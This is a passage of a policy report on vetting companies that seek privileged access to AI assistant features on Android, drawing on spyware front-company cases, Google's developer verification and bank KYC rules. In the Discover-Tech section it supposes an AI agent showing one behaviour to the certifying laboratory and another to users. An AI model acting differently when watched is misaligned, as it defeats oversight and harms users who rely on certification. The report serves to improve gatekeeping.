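Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, names two candidates, Pulse Advertise and MorningStar TEC. Pulse Advertise, based in a Dubai free zone, offers a platform for selling advertising space. MorningStar TEC calls itself a growth agency. Recorded Future thinks that they "may be" connected to Aladdin, and its case has several parts:

- The websites of both companies sat on a server address that also hosted domains associated with Intellexa.
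- Pulse Advertise's contact number matched that of Hadastech, a Czech company that had received payments from Intellexa, according to a Greek police report.
- MorningStar TEC's listed director also directs Shilo, another Czech company, whose web domain Recorded Future had previously connected to Predator's servers.
- An invoice of July 2022 to a company in the same Czech group includes a payment for a proof of concept called "Aladin".

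The shared server is the weakest evidence by itself, because a commercial web host can put unrelated customers on one address. The telephone number and the director are harder to dismiss as coincidence. Together they make a fairly strong case that the two companies belong to the Czech group, and the invoice connects that group to Aladdin. But no published evidence shows either company placing a malicious advertisement, and neither Google nor Recorded Future has said that these were the companies whose accounts the platforms closed. They may be the same companies, but so far that is a guess.

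The sources also differ on whether anyone used Aladdin. Recorded Future knew of no reports of its use against real targets. Amnesty International believes, based on its analysis of Predator's servers, that active installations supported Aladdin in 2024. Google saw malicious advertisements in use but doesn't call them Aladdin in its statement. These accounts are compatible because a customer can have a feature installed without anyone documenting an infection through it.

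#### The Czech group

The Czech companies show how a spyware vendor can divide its business so that each part looks ordinary. Most of them are linked to Dvir Horef Hazan, an Israeli businessman in the town of Krnov. VSquare, an investigative journalism network, found his name in a table of Intellexa's suppliers drawn up by the Greek financial police. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reported that he was an intermediary and supplier from at least 2019 to 2022 and earned more than €1.7 million.

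Another company that Recorded Future places in the group, PULSE FZCO, advertised cybersecurity advice. Trade records show that it sent goods to Botswana's intelligence directorate in October 2023, about a month before Recorded Future first saw Predator activity there. In the same month it sent a Kazakh company about $12.4 million of goods, under generic descriptions such as "hardware-software complex". An advertising exchange vetting Pulse Advertise would have had no reason to ask about PULSE FZCO or its shipments.

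The websites of PULSE FZCO, Pulse Advertise, MorningStar TEC and a fourth company all came online between 8 and 26 March 2024, shortly after the US Treasury sanctioned Intellexa on 5 March. The timing suggests a connection, but PULSE FZCO was already exporting in autumn 2023, so the launch dates don't show when Intellexa's associates began using these companies.

Even a genuine identity document can mislead. Czech reporters showed a woman corporate papers from Cytrox, the company that first developed the Predator spyware. The papers contained her name, a former address and a copy of her passport. She confirmed that the passport was hers but said she didn't understand why it was there, according to VSquare. An assessor who checked only whether the passport was genuine would have accepted it.

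### Discover-Tech's six years as an approved advertiser

Much more is public about Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, calls it a bridge between spyware companies and online advertising in *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026). Discover-Tech wanted the same kind of access as Intellexa. According to Kaňuchová's *Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising* (2026), customers of its platform, Controlium, could select one person by advertising ID, cookie or internet address and send them an advertisement.

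Discover-Tech applied under its own name soon after it was set up. Its founders registered it in March 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*). IAB Europe, the advertising industry body that runs a widely used system for recording consent to tracking, listed it from 2 July 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Targeted ads delivered spyware to 45 devices through a vendor Google listed*). Google listed it the same year. The company was about four months old at most when IAB Europe accepted it, so it can't have had much of a record to examine.

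Both lists relied heavily on what companies said about themselves. Neither Google nor IAB Europe has published Discover-Tech's answers, so it isn't clear whether the company lied or was able to answer every question truthfully.

#### What the gatekeepers missed

One thing they missed was that Eric Banoun, a director from 2020 to 2025, had co-founded two surveillance firms, Circles and Senpai Technologies. Citizen Lab describes these firms as closely affiliated with the spyware vendors NSO Group and Intellexa. An assessor who looked up the directors' earlier companies would have had good reason to ask why he was on the board of an advertising start-up.

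The shareholders were harder to vet. From 2020 to 2026 they included a company linked to Sara Hamou, who managed Intellexa's corporate network. An assessor would have had little reason to notice her name in 2020, but she was on the US Treasury's sanctions list from March 2024 to December 2025. A Greek court has since sentenced her to eight years in prison over a spyware scandal, and her appeal is pending. Because the shareholder was a company, an assessor would have needed to find out who was behind it, and to check again after the original approval.

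Testing the advertisements wouldn't have helped much. Each one contacted Discover-Tech's own server, which sent malicious code only to devices on a target list. All other devices, including automated scanners, received an empty reply. An AI agent whose model runs on its developer's server could work the same way. The developer could show one behaviour to the laboratory certifying the agent and another to a dozen users elsewhere, all through the same installed app.

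#### How outsiders found it

Citizen Lab and the advertising security company Confiant caught Discover-Tech, which Google and IAB Europe had not, and published together on 15 October 2026. The news network Al Jazeera had given Citizen Lab its network logs. These showed devices contacting Discover-Tech's domains, then a server that checked potential targets for Candiru, an Israeli spyware vendor, and then one that controlled Candiru's spyware. Researchers also recovered a file from an infected computer that matched Candiru's known work. They concluded with high confidence that Candiru had targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices through advertisements, in attacks that Kaňuchová dates to 2024 and 2025. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* (2026) calls this the first public confirmation of the technique.

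Discover-Tech was also careless, and might still be on the lists if it hadn't been. It had published the code of Controlium's user interface on the login page and left nearly four billion bidding records open to anyone who found the server.

The records show that Discover-Tech won about 442 million advertising slots between March and June 2026 for only roughly $109,000, or 25 cents per thousand. Its advertisements appeared in about 75,000 apps. Smalley (2026) reports in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* that some reached devices on NATO networks, though the researchers did not say how many officials' devices were compromised.

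Most of these advertisements probably didn't infect anyone. *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say* (Satter, 2026) reports that Confiant said it could connect only a tiny fraction of them to Candiru. But Citizen Lab found no evidence of legitimate advertising, and thinks the company used the wider traffic to profile people. Citizen Lab's statement that Discover-Tech "appears to be a front" is an assessment, as Rijo points out, whereas the logs and bidding records are direct evidence. Discover-Tech did not answer Citizen Lab's questions by the deadline.

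Discover-Tech differs from the usual picture of a front company in that it seems to have hidden its customers more carefully than it hid the people who ran it. A gatekeeper could have learned something from its board without tracing ownership through any shell companies, but would still have had to work out who was paying for the advertisements.

#### How long it lasted

Google removed Discover-Tech in early October 2026, after learning of the findings. Citizen Lab says that IAB Europe removed it on 8 October, though Rijo could not confirm this. If those dates are right, IAB Europe listed the company for six years and three months. A third industry body, the Trustworthy Accountability Group, still listed it on 19 October.

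By December 2025, Google's threat researchers had identified companies that Intellexa created to buy advertisements. But for another ten months, Google's vendor list included Discover-Tech, which had a shareholder linked to Intellexa's corporate manager. Perhaps the researchers had no information about Discover-Tech, or perhaps nobody compared their findings with the list. A platform operator with excellent spyware investigators can still approve a spyware company if the people who handle applications don't work with the investigators.

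### Hermit and the Apple certificate

Hermit, spyware attributed to the Italian company RCS Lab, avoided Apple's app review by using a certificate meant for businesses' internal apps. Apple reviews apps before they enter its store, but makes an exception for apps that businesses write for their own employees. A business in the Apple Developer Enterprise Program can use its certificate to sign an app and install it on any iPhone without review.

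In June 2022, Google's Threat Analysis Group described the scheme in *Spyware vendor targets users in Italy and Kazakhstan*. The attackers sent targets a link to what looked like an app from their mobile carrier. Google believes that in some cases an internet provider had first cut off the target's mobile data, so that the app seemed to offer a repair. The iPhone version was signed with a valid certificate issued to 3-1 Mobile SRL, a company enrolled in Apple's programme, so the phone accepted it.

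Apple's current rules require a legal entity with at least 100 employees, limit the programme to internal apps and include a verification interview. Apple has not explained which checks 3-1 Mobile went through, or when. 3-1 Mobile might have applied on RCS Lab's behalf, sold the use of its certificate, or lost control of it. These possibilities call for different defences, but the public record doesn't show which one happened.

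Apple had approved a company, 3-1 Mobile, to distribute apps to the company's own staff, and someone used that approval to distribute spyware to strangers. Apple missed this, and outside researchers again discovered it. Lookout, a mobile security company, published on the spyware, Hermit, a week before Google did. Apple then told reporters that it had revoked the accounts and certificates it knew to be involved. No one has published when 3-1 Mobile received its certificate, so the length of its access is unknown.

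Apple had dealt with a similar case in 2019, when Lookout found an iPhone version of Exodus, another Italian spyware product, signed with enterprise certificates in the name of a company called Connexxa. Apple revoked the certificates, which stopped the app from working, but three years later another spyware maker used the same Apple enterprise programme.

### Measurement Systems and the code inside other people's apps

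Measurement Systems, a company registered in Panama, paid developers to include its software library, a package of ready-made code, in their apps. On Android, a library can use any permission the user has given the app that contains it, so the company never had to ask users for permission itself. For example, if a user lets a prayer app read the phone's location to calculate prayer times, the library can read it too.

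Researchers at AppCensus, a company that analyses what apps do with data, found the library in apps that included Muslim prayer tools, a speed-camera detector and a code scanner. The library collected precise locations, email addresses, phone numbers and text copied to the clipboard. Byron Tau and Robert McMillan of the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2022 that the apps had reached at least 60 million devices. They used corporate records and web registrations to connect Measurement Systems to a Virginia contractor that does cyber-intelligence work for US security agencies. Measurement Systems denied the allegations and said it knew of no such connection.

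Both the app developers and Google could have intervened. The developers could have asked why a company would pay for data about their users, though Measurement Systems' explanation was that it collected data for internet providers, financial firms and energy companies. Google reviewed the apps, but the library's maker was not itself an applicant. No published evidence shows that Google examined Measurement Systems before the researchers complained.

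AppCensus reported its findings to Google in October 2021, and Google removed the apps about five months later, on 25 March 2022. Developers could relist their apps once they had removed the library. The library also had access before the report, but it is less clear when the first app included it.

An agent developer could introduce the same problem. Suppose that an honest start-up passes certification for screen automation and then adds an outside company's analytics library to its assistant. The library could see the user's screen through the assistant, even though its maker never applied for access. Vetting the start-up's owners would not reveal this, because they might not know either.

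#### The certificate authority with the same officers

One gatekeeper, the Firefox maker Mozilla, did later act on a company's connections to Measurement Systems. The company, TrustCor, was a certificate authority, one of the companies browsers rely on to confirm that a website is what it claims to be. In November 2022, Joseph Menn reported in the Washington Post that TrustCor's Panamanian records listed the same officers as those of Measurement Systems. Mozilla questioned TrustCor in public and then decided to stop trusting new certificates from it.

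No one had shown that TrustCor had issued a bad certificate, and the company denied wrongdoing. Mozilla decided that the unanswered concerns outweighed the benefit of continuing to trust it. Such a decision is hard on an honest company with suspect business partners. But a malicious certificate authority could do great harm before anyone noticed, and an operator that waited for proof of misuse would probably get it too late. The same argument applies to an agent that can read mailboxes, although a certifier working under EU rules might have less freedom to act on suspicion.

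### Leased addresses on the mobile network

Surveillance firms have also rented access to the system that mobile operators use to find one another's customers. When a customer travels abroad, operators exchange messages about the phone's location so that calls can reach it. SS7, an older set of rules for these messages, largely treats anyone on the network as a trustworthy operator. Each participant sends messages from an address called a global title, and some operators lease theirs to other companies, for example to send bulk text messages. A company that leases one can request a phone's location from a foreign network, and the request appears to come from the operator that owns the address.

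In December 2020, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian reported that Rayzone, an Israeli surveillance company, appeared to have leased access from Sure Guernsey, a small operator in the Channel Islands, in the first half of 2018. Sure said that it did not directly or knowingly lease addresses for tracking people. But an operator that asks its customers few questions will usually know little about how they use the addresses, and the public reports don't describe what Sure asked.

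RCS Lab, the company behind Hermit, is also linked to this trade through its affiliate Tykelab. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found in 2022 that Tykelab had used dozens of phone networks, many on remote Pacific islands, to send tens of thousands of tracking messages around the world. Lookout had separately said it suspected that Tykelab, which would have looked to an outsider like a telecommunications services provider, was a front company.

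Journalists and telecoms security specialists uncovered most of this, rather than the lessors, so the start and end dates of individual leases are mostly unknown. A tenant that loses one lease can look for another small operator that needs the money. In April 2025, Ofcom, Britain's telecoms regulator, decided that better checks on tenants would not be enough. It banned new leases of British addresses immediately and gave most existing leases a year to end.

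In this market, several hundred lessors could each grant access to the same system, so a phone's location was only as safe as the least careful of them. Likewise, if several certifiers can approve Android assistants, an applicant will look for the most lenient one.

### How often spyware vendors change names and countries

The broadest public data on the industry suggest that the corporate arrangements in these cases, at least, are common. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, of which 49 are spyware vendors. The rest are 36 subsidiaries, 32 holding companies, 24 partner firms, 20 suppliers, 95 investors and 179 individuals. The subsidiaries, holding companies, partners and suppliers total 112, or more than two per vendor on average.

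If a spyware vendor's associates applied through a company chosen at random from the non-investor companies in the data, the vendor's own name would be on the form less than a third of the time. Real applicants would surely avoid the vendor's well-known name, so a list of known vendors would catch even fewer.

The Atlantic Council lists shifting corporate identities and moves between jurisdictions among the main patterns it found. The report gives no rates for these patterns, such as the share of vendors that change their name in a given year. It covers only companies that researchers could identify, so the best-hidden ones are missing. The council published a second edition, *Mythical Beasts* (2025), a year later to track changes in the market.

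Candiru registered under that name in 2014 and had changed its name four times by 2020, to DF Associates, Grindavik Solutions, Taveta and then Saito Tech, according to Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021). An American company reportedly bought it for $30 million, and it now operates as Integrity Labs. Cytrox began in 2017, and its ownership passed to WiSpear in 2018 and to a Hungarian holding company in 2020. Intellexa has sold its Predator spyware under the names Helios, Nova, Green Arrow and Red Arrow.

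An honest company may also change its name, sell itself or move to Dubai. The people behind these vendors seem to stay active longer than the companies do. Recorded Future describes a core of individuals and facilitators who keep reappearing, and the Atlantic Council found founders who had started several vendors. Banoun and Hamou fit this pattern, and so does the director shared by MorningStar TEC and Shilo. A record of the people behind refused applicants should therefore stay useful longer than a list of company names, though tracing those people takes substantial work and a vendor can always find a director with no history.

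### Signs at application and signs that came later

The table lists what an assessor could plausibly have noticed when each company asked for access and, separately, what emerged only through the company's conduct or a later investigation. It lists Pulse Advertise and MorningStar TEC as suspects because no one has confirmed that they held advertising accounts.

| Company | Visible at application | Visible only afterwards |
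|---|---|---|
| Pulse Advertise and MorningStar TEC | A phone number and a director shared with other companies; a partly broken website | The leaked "Aladin" invoice; the Greek police report |
| Discover-Tech | No track record; a director from the surveillance industry | Code sent only to chosen devices; Al Jazeera's logs; the exposed bidding records |
| 3-1 Mobile | Not known | Its certificate on a spyware app |
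| Measurement Systems | Registration in Panama; payments for data about other companies' users | What the library collected; the reported link to a US contractor |
| Rayzone | A surveillance business, if it gave its own name | Suspicious location requests from leased addresses |

Some of the signs in the middle column could be recognized only with other information. Pulse Advertise's phone number, for example, was suspicious only to someone who already had Hadastech's number and knew why Hadastech mattered. A single advertising exchange in 2024 would probably have had neither the number nor that knowledge. Shared records of refused applicants, which Android's certifiers will need anyway, would make such matches easier to spot. AI developers also need shared records of the accounts people open to copy their models.

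Hindsight also makes the signs look stronger than they were. Many honest small businesses have faulty websites, and the broken tab on MorningStar TEC's site seems telling only once Recorded Future has explained who runs the company. Thousands of lawful firms register in Panama or a Dubai free zone, and every start-up lacks a track record. None of the investigations counted how many innocent companies share these features, so their findings don't justify refusing an applicant for any one of them. Banoun's directorship is the best of the early signs because it would have given an assessor a specific question to ask, which an honest company could have answered.

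The later evidence is stronger, but most of it came from places a platform operator can't normally look: a victim's network, a leaked archive, a police file, or a spyware company's unsecured server. Operators can collect some evidence themselves by logging what approved companies do. For instance, Google could have compared the code that Discover-Tech's ads delivered to different people, although with a few dozen targets among hundreds of millions of views, it would have needed luck or a tip.

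Even an operator that recognises a barred company may be unwilling to show how it did so. WhatsApp told a US court that NSO Group was behind 23 new accounts, despite an injunction against the company. It withheld the technical markers it had used to attribute the accounts, because they could have shown NSO how to avoid detection. Rijo reports that on 16 October 2026 the judge declined to hold NSO in contempt. A certifier that refuses an applicant on similar evidence could have to choose on appeal between revealing its methods to a suspected spyware vendor and giving reasons too weak to defend.

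## Confirming the applicant's legal identity

Before an operator can investigate who owns an applicant, it has to confirm that the applicant exists and is really the one applying. Google already does this on a large scale through its Android developer verification programme, which requires developers to give their legal names and register their apps, whatever the apps do. The programme is separate from the certification that the EU lets Google require for the five restricted features. But most companies that seek certification in 2027 will probably have been verified already, because they will want their assistants to install normally.

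### The first phase, from 30 September 2026

Google has verified developers on its Play store since 2023. Frey (2025) announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that Google would extend the requirement to apps from every other source. The rule applies to certified Android devices (those Google has approved to carry its own apps) that run Android 7 or later.

The first phase was smaller than planned. Frey had written that from September 2026 any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand would need a verified developer. When the rule took effect on 30 September, it covered only apps from the seven stores that Forsythe (2026) had listed in June in *Android developer verification*: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi. Google states in its *Frequently asked questions* that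 other stores and sideloaded apps, which users install directly from a website or a file, stay outside the rule until the global rollout. However, Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, described sideloaders as already facing extra steps.

Google justifies the programme mainly by the amount of malware in sideloaded apps, so the first phase leaves out the apps Google is most worried about. Even good results from the four countries would reveal little about whether verification reduces that malware.

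The global rollout begins in January 2027. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) quotes Google's plan to start with the same seven distributors and reach every source and country over several months. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Because a few very popular apps make up a large share of installs, the remainder could still include thousands of small apps.

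### What each check proves

A developer opens either a personal account or an organisation account. An individual sends photo ID and proof of address, while a company must provide more. Google estimates in *Register for full distribution* that the process takes about ten minutes if the applicant has everything ready. The last column of the table assumes a properly registered front company whose director agreed to take the post.

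| What the company supplies | What it proves | What it leaves unproved | What a registered front already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name and address, through a Google payments profile | The details match the company's papers | Whether anyone works at the address | A registered name and an office address |
| A representative's government ID | A person of that name exists | Whether that person runs the company | A director's passport |
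| A registration document | An authority has registered the company | Who owns it and what it does | A certificate of incorporation |
| A D-U-N-S number | A business directory lists the company | Whether the listing rests on more than the company's own account | A number, free on request |
| A website | The applicant controls the domain | Whether the business on the site is real | A website |
| A phone number and email address | Someone can receive messages there | Who that person is | Both |
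| A $25 fee | The applicant can pay | Where the money came from | More than $25 |
| The app's signing key | The applicant controls the app | What the app will do | A key it made itself |

When Google verifies a company as an Android developer, it checks the ID of only one person, who can be anyone with legal authority to represent the company, such as a director. Its Australian rules, in *Android Developer Verification*, accept that person's ID from any country, although an individual developer has to show an Australian one. A spyware vendor could therefore pay someone abroad to be the director of its front company. That person would really be the director and could submit a genuine passport without lying. Google's instructions in *Verify your Android developer identity information* describe documents and codes but no interview, which might reveal whether the director knows what the company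 makes.

The website check is more useful against a stolen identity. The applicant has to link the site to its developer account through Search Console, Google's service for website owners. If a different Google account has registered the site there, that account's holder receives a request to approve or refuse the link. A thief with copies of an established company's papers would probably fail at this point, and the company would learn that someone was using its name. The thief could avoid this by registering a new company in an innocent person's name. The check would not have protected the woman whose passport turned up in Cytrox's corporate papers, because she had no website.

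A D-U-N-S number is a nine-digit identifier from Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells business information. To get one, a business supplies its legal name, physical address, phone number and structure, according to Deonde's *How to Obtain a DUNS Number for Google Play Store Registration*. Google then requires the name on the registration document to match the name in Dun & Bradstreet's record. This check should catch mistakes and crude forgeries, but if the record comes from the registration and the company's own answers, a registered front company will pass too.

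Requiring a D-U-N-S number may hinder front companies mostly by delaying them. Google warns in *Required information to create an Android Developer Console account* that getting a new number can take up to 30 days, and it refuses extensions to companies that don't have one. Government bodies, and companies in countries that Dun & Bradstreet doesn't serve, can ask Google for another way to verify.

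Google also says that unsupported documents are the main reason verification fails. Many of those failures probably come from honest applicants who sent the wrong certificate, since anyone who sets up companies for a living would know which one to send.

Some checks use cryptographic signing keys instead of paperwork. Every Android app has a package name, such as com.example.notes, and its developer signs each version with a private key. A phone normally accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key. To register an app that already has users, the developer proves possession of the key by adding a short code from Google to the app, signing the app and uploading it. For an app that nobody has installed yet, Google asks only for the public certificate, according to *Registering Android package names*.

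A valid signature is strong evidence that the applicant controls an app people already use, but it doesn't show who wrote the app. When several developers use the same package name, Google's rules in *Register on Android Developer Console* give priority to the signing key used for more than half of known installs. If no key has a majority, any key with at least 50 installs qualifies. A pirated copy with more installs than the original would therefore seem to have the better claim, unless Google made an exception. Apps and keys can also change hands, and criminals already buy and sell code-signing certificates.

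Users see very little of this information. Google keeps the contact details private and uses the developer name, which can differ from the legal name, mainly for internal purposes. Someone who sideloads a registered app learns that Google has identified its developer, but not who the developer is.

Apple asks organisations for nearly the same things: a D-U-N-S number, a legal entity and not just a trade name, a website on their own domain, and a representative with authority to sign contracts for them. The fee is $99 a year. A registered front company would pass these checks too. The 100-employee minimum for Apple's enterprise programme is harder for a front to meet, but the same rule would exclude most start-ups with a good assistant.

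### Checking the person and not the app

Frey compared verification to an airport ID check, which confirms a traveller's identity and is separate from bag screening. Google doesn't examine the app during verification, and it tells developers with confidential projects that the process collects no information about an app's content or functions.

Such a check can't identify a first offence, but it helps afterwards. When Google removes a harmful app, it can also bar the developer, who then needs a new identity to return. In a hypothetical example, a scammer's app survives for five days before Google removes it, and the scammer's next company waits 30 days for its D-U-N-S number. A scammer who used one company at a time would be active for five days in every 35, or a seventh of the time. If developers could remain anonymous, the scammer could return the same afternoon. But a scammer who registered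 seven companies in advance and used them in turn could still be active continuously. A personal account doesn't need a D-U-N-S number, only someone's ID and proof of address.

Checking an applicant's name against a list of suspects won't catch a new front company, because it won't be on the list. Discover-Tech would probably have passed an identity check at any time during its six years as an approved vendor, because it applied under its own name. The checks would catch more if the operator compared applicants with one another, since a shared phone number like Pulse Advertise's can connect a new company to a known one. Google's public instructions don't describe such comparisons, though Google holds much of the data needed to make them.

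The airport comparison is also too generous in two other ways. The accountant who passed Google's check can give the account's password to someone else the next morning, whereas an airport checks the person who is about to fly. Google also can't see what happens to screenshots on a developer's own server, while an airport can search every bag. Agent interfaces therefore have weaker safeguards to back up the identity check than ordinary apps do.

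### Google's evidence about malware

Google gives no method for its main statistic. Frey wrote that a recent analysis had found "over 50 times more malware" from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Seven months later, in a March 2026 post, Forsythe put the figure at over 90 times. Neither defined malware, described the sample, or explained whether the figure compares harmful apps, harmful installs, or the share of installs that are harmful.

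Suppose one in every ten app installs is sideloaded. If sideloading causes 50 times as many harmful installs as Play in total, a sideloaded install is 450 times as likely to be harmful as one from Play. But if the 50 already compares rates per install, sideloading causes only about five and a half times as many harmful installs in total. It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* treats the figure as a rate, which is a reasonable guess, but Frey's wording is ambiguous.

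A count of different apps would measure something else. Google reports that its scanner, Play Protect, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2025. Criminals can automatically generate slightly different copies of one program, so such a count can rise without any more victims. The increase from 50 to 90 might reflect more malware outside Play, less of it inside, better detection, or a changed method.

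Older research supports the general claim that sideloading is riskier, though by smaller multiples. In its Android security report for 2018, Google used a clearer measure, the share of devices with a potentially harmful app. This was 0.08% among devices that used only Play and eight times as high, though still only about 0.64%, among those that also installed apps from elsewhere. *ModZoo* (2024), an independent study of altered versions of popular apps, found them ten times more likely than the official versions to be marked as malicious. People who look for altered apps often want paid features for free, so the result may not apply to an open-source calendar.

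Google Play can also be the larger source of malware in absolute terms. Researchers from NortonLifeLock and the IMDEA Software Institute studied 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019. According to NDTV, they traced 67.2% of malicious installs to Play, attributed this to its huge volume of downloads, and thought its defences mostly worked. If Google's figure of 50 is a ratio of total harmful installs, the balance must have reversed since then. It seems more likely that the figure compares rates or numbers of apps.

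All these figures compare places to get apps, not verified developers with unverified ones. Play differs from the open web in many ways, and Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes there. A developer who verified her identity but kept distributing from her own website would get none of those checks before release. It would therefore be a mistake to expect identity verification to cut sideloaded malware by a factor of 50 or 90.

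The best evidence on verification should come from Google Play, where Google introduced it in 2023. Frey wrote that Google had "seen firsthand" how it helped, but gave no before-and-after figures. Google reports that in 2025 it banned more than 80,000 bad developer accounts and blocked over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies. It credits verification together with mandatory pre-review checks and testing requirements, so nobody outside Google can separate their effects. The number of bans is also hard to interpret, because a fall could mean either that verification had deterred criminals or that Google was catching fewer of them. The 2025 total does show that many bad developers still had accounts.

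Verification may well reduce repeat scams, because it makes starting again slower and more expensive for scammers. Researchers could measure the effect during the global rollout, since the rule will apply in some countries before others. Google would need to publish the share of infected devices in each country before and after the change.

### Ways to install unverified apps

Apps from developers who haven't verified their identity can still be installed in several ways. Android Debug Bridge, a tool for installing apps from a connected computer, works as before. Organisations can distribute unregistered apps to the phones they manage, because their own administrators have vetted the apps. The checks also don't run on devices physically in comprehensively sanctioned countries.

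Students and hobbyists can open a free limited distribution account with only an email address. Google originally let such an account share apps with 20 devices and, Pogorelec reports, has since raised the cap to 50. This is a sensible concession, but it also suits a spyware vendor with only a dozen targets, though the vendor would have to get each target's phone authorised first. The account doesn't give the app privileged access, so the vendor would still depend on older methods such as abusing accessibility features.

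Users can also allow unverified apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. They enable developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and authenticate again. They can then allow the apps for seven days or indefinitely. The restart cuts off a scammer who is on the phone or watching the screen remotely, and the wait gives the user time to ask someone else.

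This delay works best against scams that depend on panic. It will do less against investment and romance scams, where the scammer may have talked to the victim for weeks and can easily call back the next day. A user who has chosen "indefinitely" sees only a warning before later installs. Even so, the flow is a practical model for the user bypass that Google's executives criticise in the EU decision. Google could propose the same restart and waiting period before a user grants screen automation to an uncertified assistant.

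### Objections and Google's replies

F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, says it can't comply on behalf of the apps' developers because it can't take over their app identities or force independent contributors to register with Google, Android Authority reports. F-Droid warned that the requirement would end the project. In a July 2026 post, quoted at length in *Android is almost dead* (Holwerda, 2026), it called Google's verification service a virus that half of humanity might already have on its phones. F-Droid is right that the service stops the ordinary installation of apps from developers who have not registered with Google, though "virus" is a polemical word for a documented system service.

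Google has published a guide to registering apps on open-source stores and built interfaces that let a store register apps for developers who authorise it. These save work, but someone still has to verify an identity for each app. They can't help if the developer has moved on. Google says that a developer who has lost the signing key can't register the app under its existing name, and an unregistered app can't receive updates unless the user enables the advanced flow or uses the computer tool. A volunteer who inherits an old app could therefore meet Google's requirements and still have to start again under a new name.

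Other critics worry more about the developers' safety. The Free Software Foundation Europe says in *DMA*, a summary of its submission to the European Commission, that registration could expose some developers to surveillance and retaliation. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) also warns about developers' safety and privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asks why Google needs a driver's licence to judge whether an app is safe, and why it wants a database of almost every Android developer worldwide.

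Google answers the question about the licence by saying that it isn't judging the app and uses the information only to verify identity and let developers register their apps. It also says in *Understanding Android developer verification* that its legal process for answering government demands will not change. This is not very reassuring for someone who writes an app for protesters, because Google would hold a name and address that it didn't hold before, and a court could order it to hand them over.

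Google tells developers who want to stay unverified to use a limited account, which covers up to 50 devices, or to reach users who have enabled the advanced flow, which requires them to disable a protection and wait a day. The limited account would be enough for a small group of friends, but an app for a protest movement needs to reach far more devices. If thousands of frightened people have to go through the advanced flow, many of them won't install the app.

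Sanctions create a similar problem. Google says the law bars it from doing business with people in sanctioned countries, so developers there can't verify their identities. A programmer in Iran could still give an app to her neighbours, whose phones don't run the check. Once the global rollout reaches Germany, her cousin there would have to use one of the special routes to install it.

A trusted foundation could publish an endangered developer's app under its own name. The foundation would then be applying on behalf of someone it conceals, as a front company does. An operator that wanted to allow this could let known foundations declare the arrangement without naming the developer, and hold them responsible for the app. But a spyware vendor would also want a respectable organisation to vouch for an anonymous programmer, so the operator would have to choose those foundations carefully.

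The third complaint concerns Google's power over stores it doesn't own. In February 2026, organisations including the Tor Project, Proton and F-Droid signed an open letter against the programme. According to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android*, they asked Google to withdraw mandatory registration for apps outside its own store. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google to reverse* describes their fear that Google could disable any app anywhere in Android. Google replies that developers remain free to distribute through any store or website. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Rival stores can choose which apps to carry, but Google decides whose apps install normally, so a government that wanted to suppress an app could pressure Google.

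Some critics accept that the security problem is real. *Android Developer Verification Discourse*, a long assessment by an open-source developer, calls malware a serious concern both on and off Google Play. Much of the dispute is about whether a central register is a proportionate response, which is hard to judge while Google's evidence is so limited.

### The cost to volunteers and to funded adversaries

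Verification costs almost everyone little money. If a scammer already spends $500 on a company and its papers, a $25 fee adds 5%. The fee is trivial for a spyware vendor that is paying a director and lawyers, and its front company needed most of the documents anyway to open a bank account. A volunteer who gives away a free app could probably pay the $25 but may resent it.

The other burdens of verification fall less evenly. A funded adversary can pay someone else to put their name on the form. A volunteer usually can't, and for a developer at risk from her own government, the whole burden is disclosing her name. Verification is therefore harder on volunteers than on funded adversaries. It is also hard on repeat scammers, who need many identities and lose one with every ban. Google presents the programme mainly as a defence against repeat offenders, and the trade may be worthwhile for that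 purpose, but it is a poor one if the aim is to stop an intelligence service.

The case for requiring a legal identity is stronger for companies that want privileged access to agent interfaces than for other developers. An assistant with screen automation can read messages from people who never installed it, and a company that runs such a service will rarely need to be anonymous. An operator could require verified identities for the restricted features without requiring them from developers of simple apps such as calculators.

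The FSFE, however, told the Commission in response to the April draft that no developer should need a Google account or any agreement with Google to use Android's interoperability features. The independent certifiers in the final decision might partly solve this. A certifier could check and keep the developer's documents, and tell Google only that the assistant had qualified. Google would then hold no file on the developer, but it also couldn't compare the developer with the accounts it had already banned unless the certifier asked it to search for particular names, phone numbers or keys. A government could still demand the file from the certifier.

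## Finding out who owns and controls the applicant

Identity checks can show that a company exists and that its director is a real person, but not whether someone else owns the company or tells the director what to do. Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to find this out about their customers. The banks' procedure, usually called know-your-customer (KYC), is the most developed model a platform operator could borrow.

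### How a bank checks a company

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for KYC. FATF (2012) defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. A company can't be a beneficial owner, so whoever vets the applicant has to keep tracing ownership and control until they reach a human being.

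The EU has turned these standards into detailed rules in its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, published on EUR-Lex. Banks must follow it from 10 July 2027, ten weeks after Google has to start accepting applications for Android's restricted features. Suppose a small company that makes a translation assistant asks for a bank account. The bank has to:

1. Identify the company from its name, registered office, registration number and representatives, and confirm that the person applying may act for it.
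2. Trace the beneficial owners, verify their identity, and understand any chain of companies between them and the customer.
3. Find out what the account is for, how much money will pass through it, and where the money comes from and goes.
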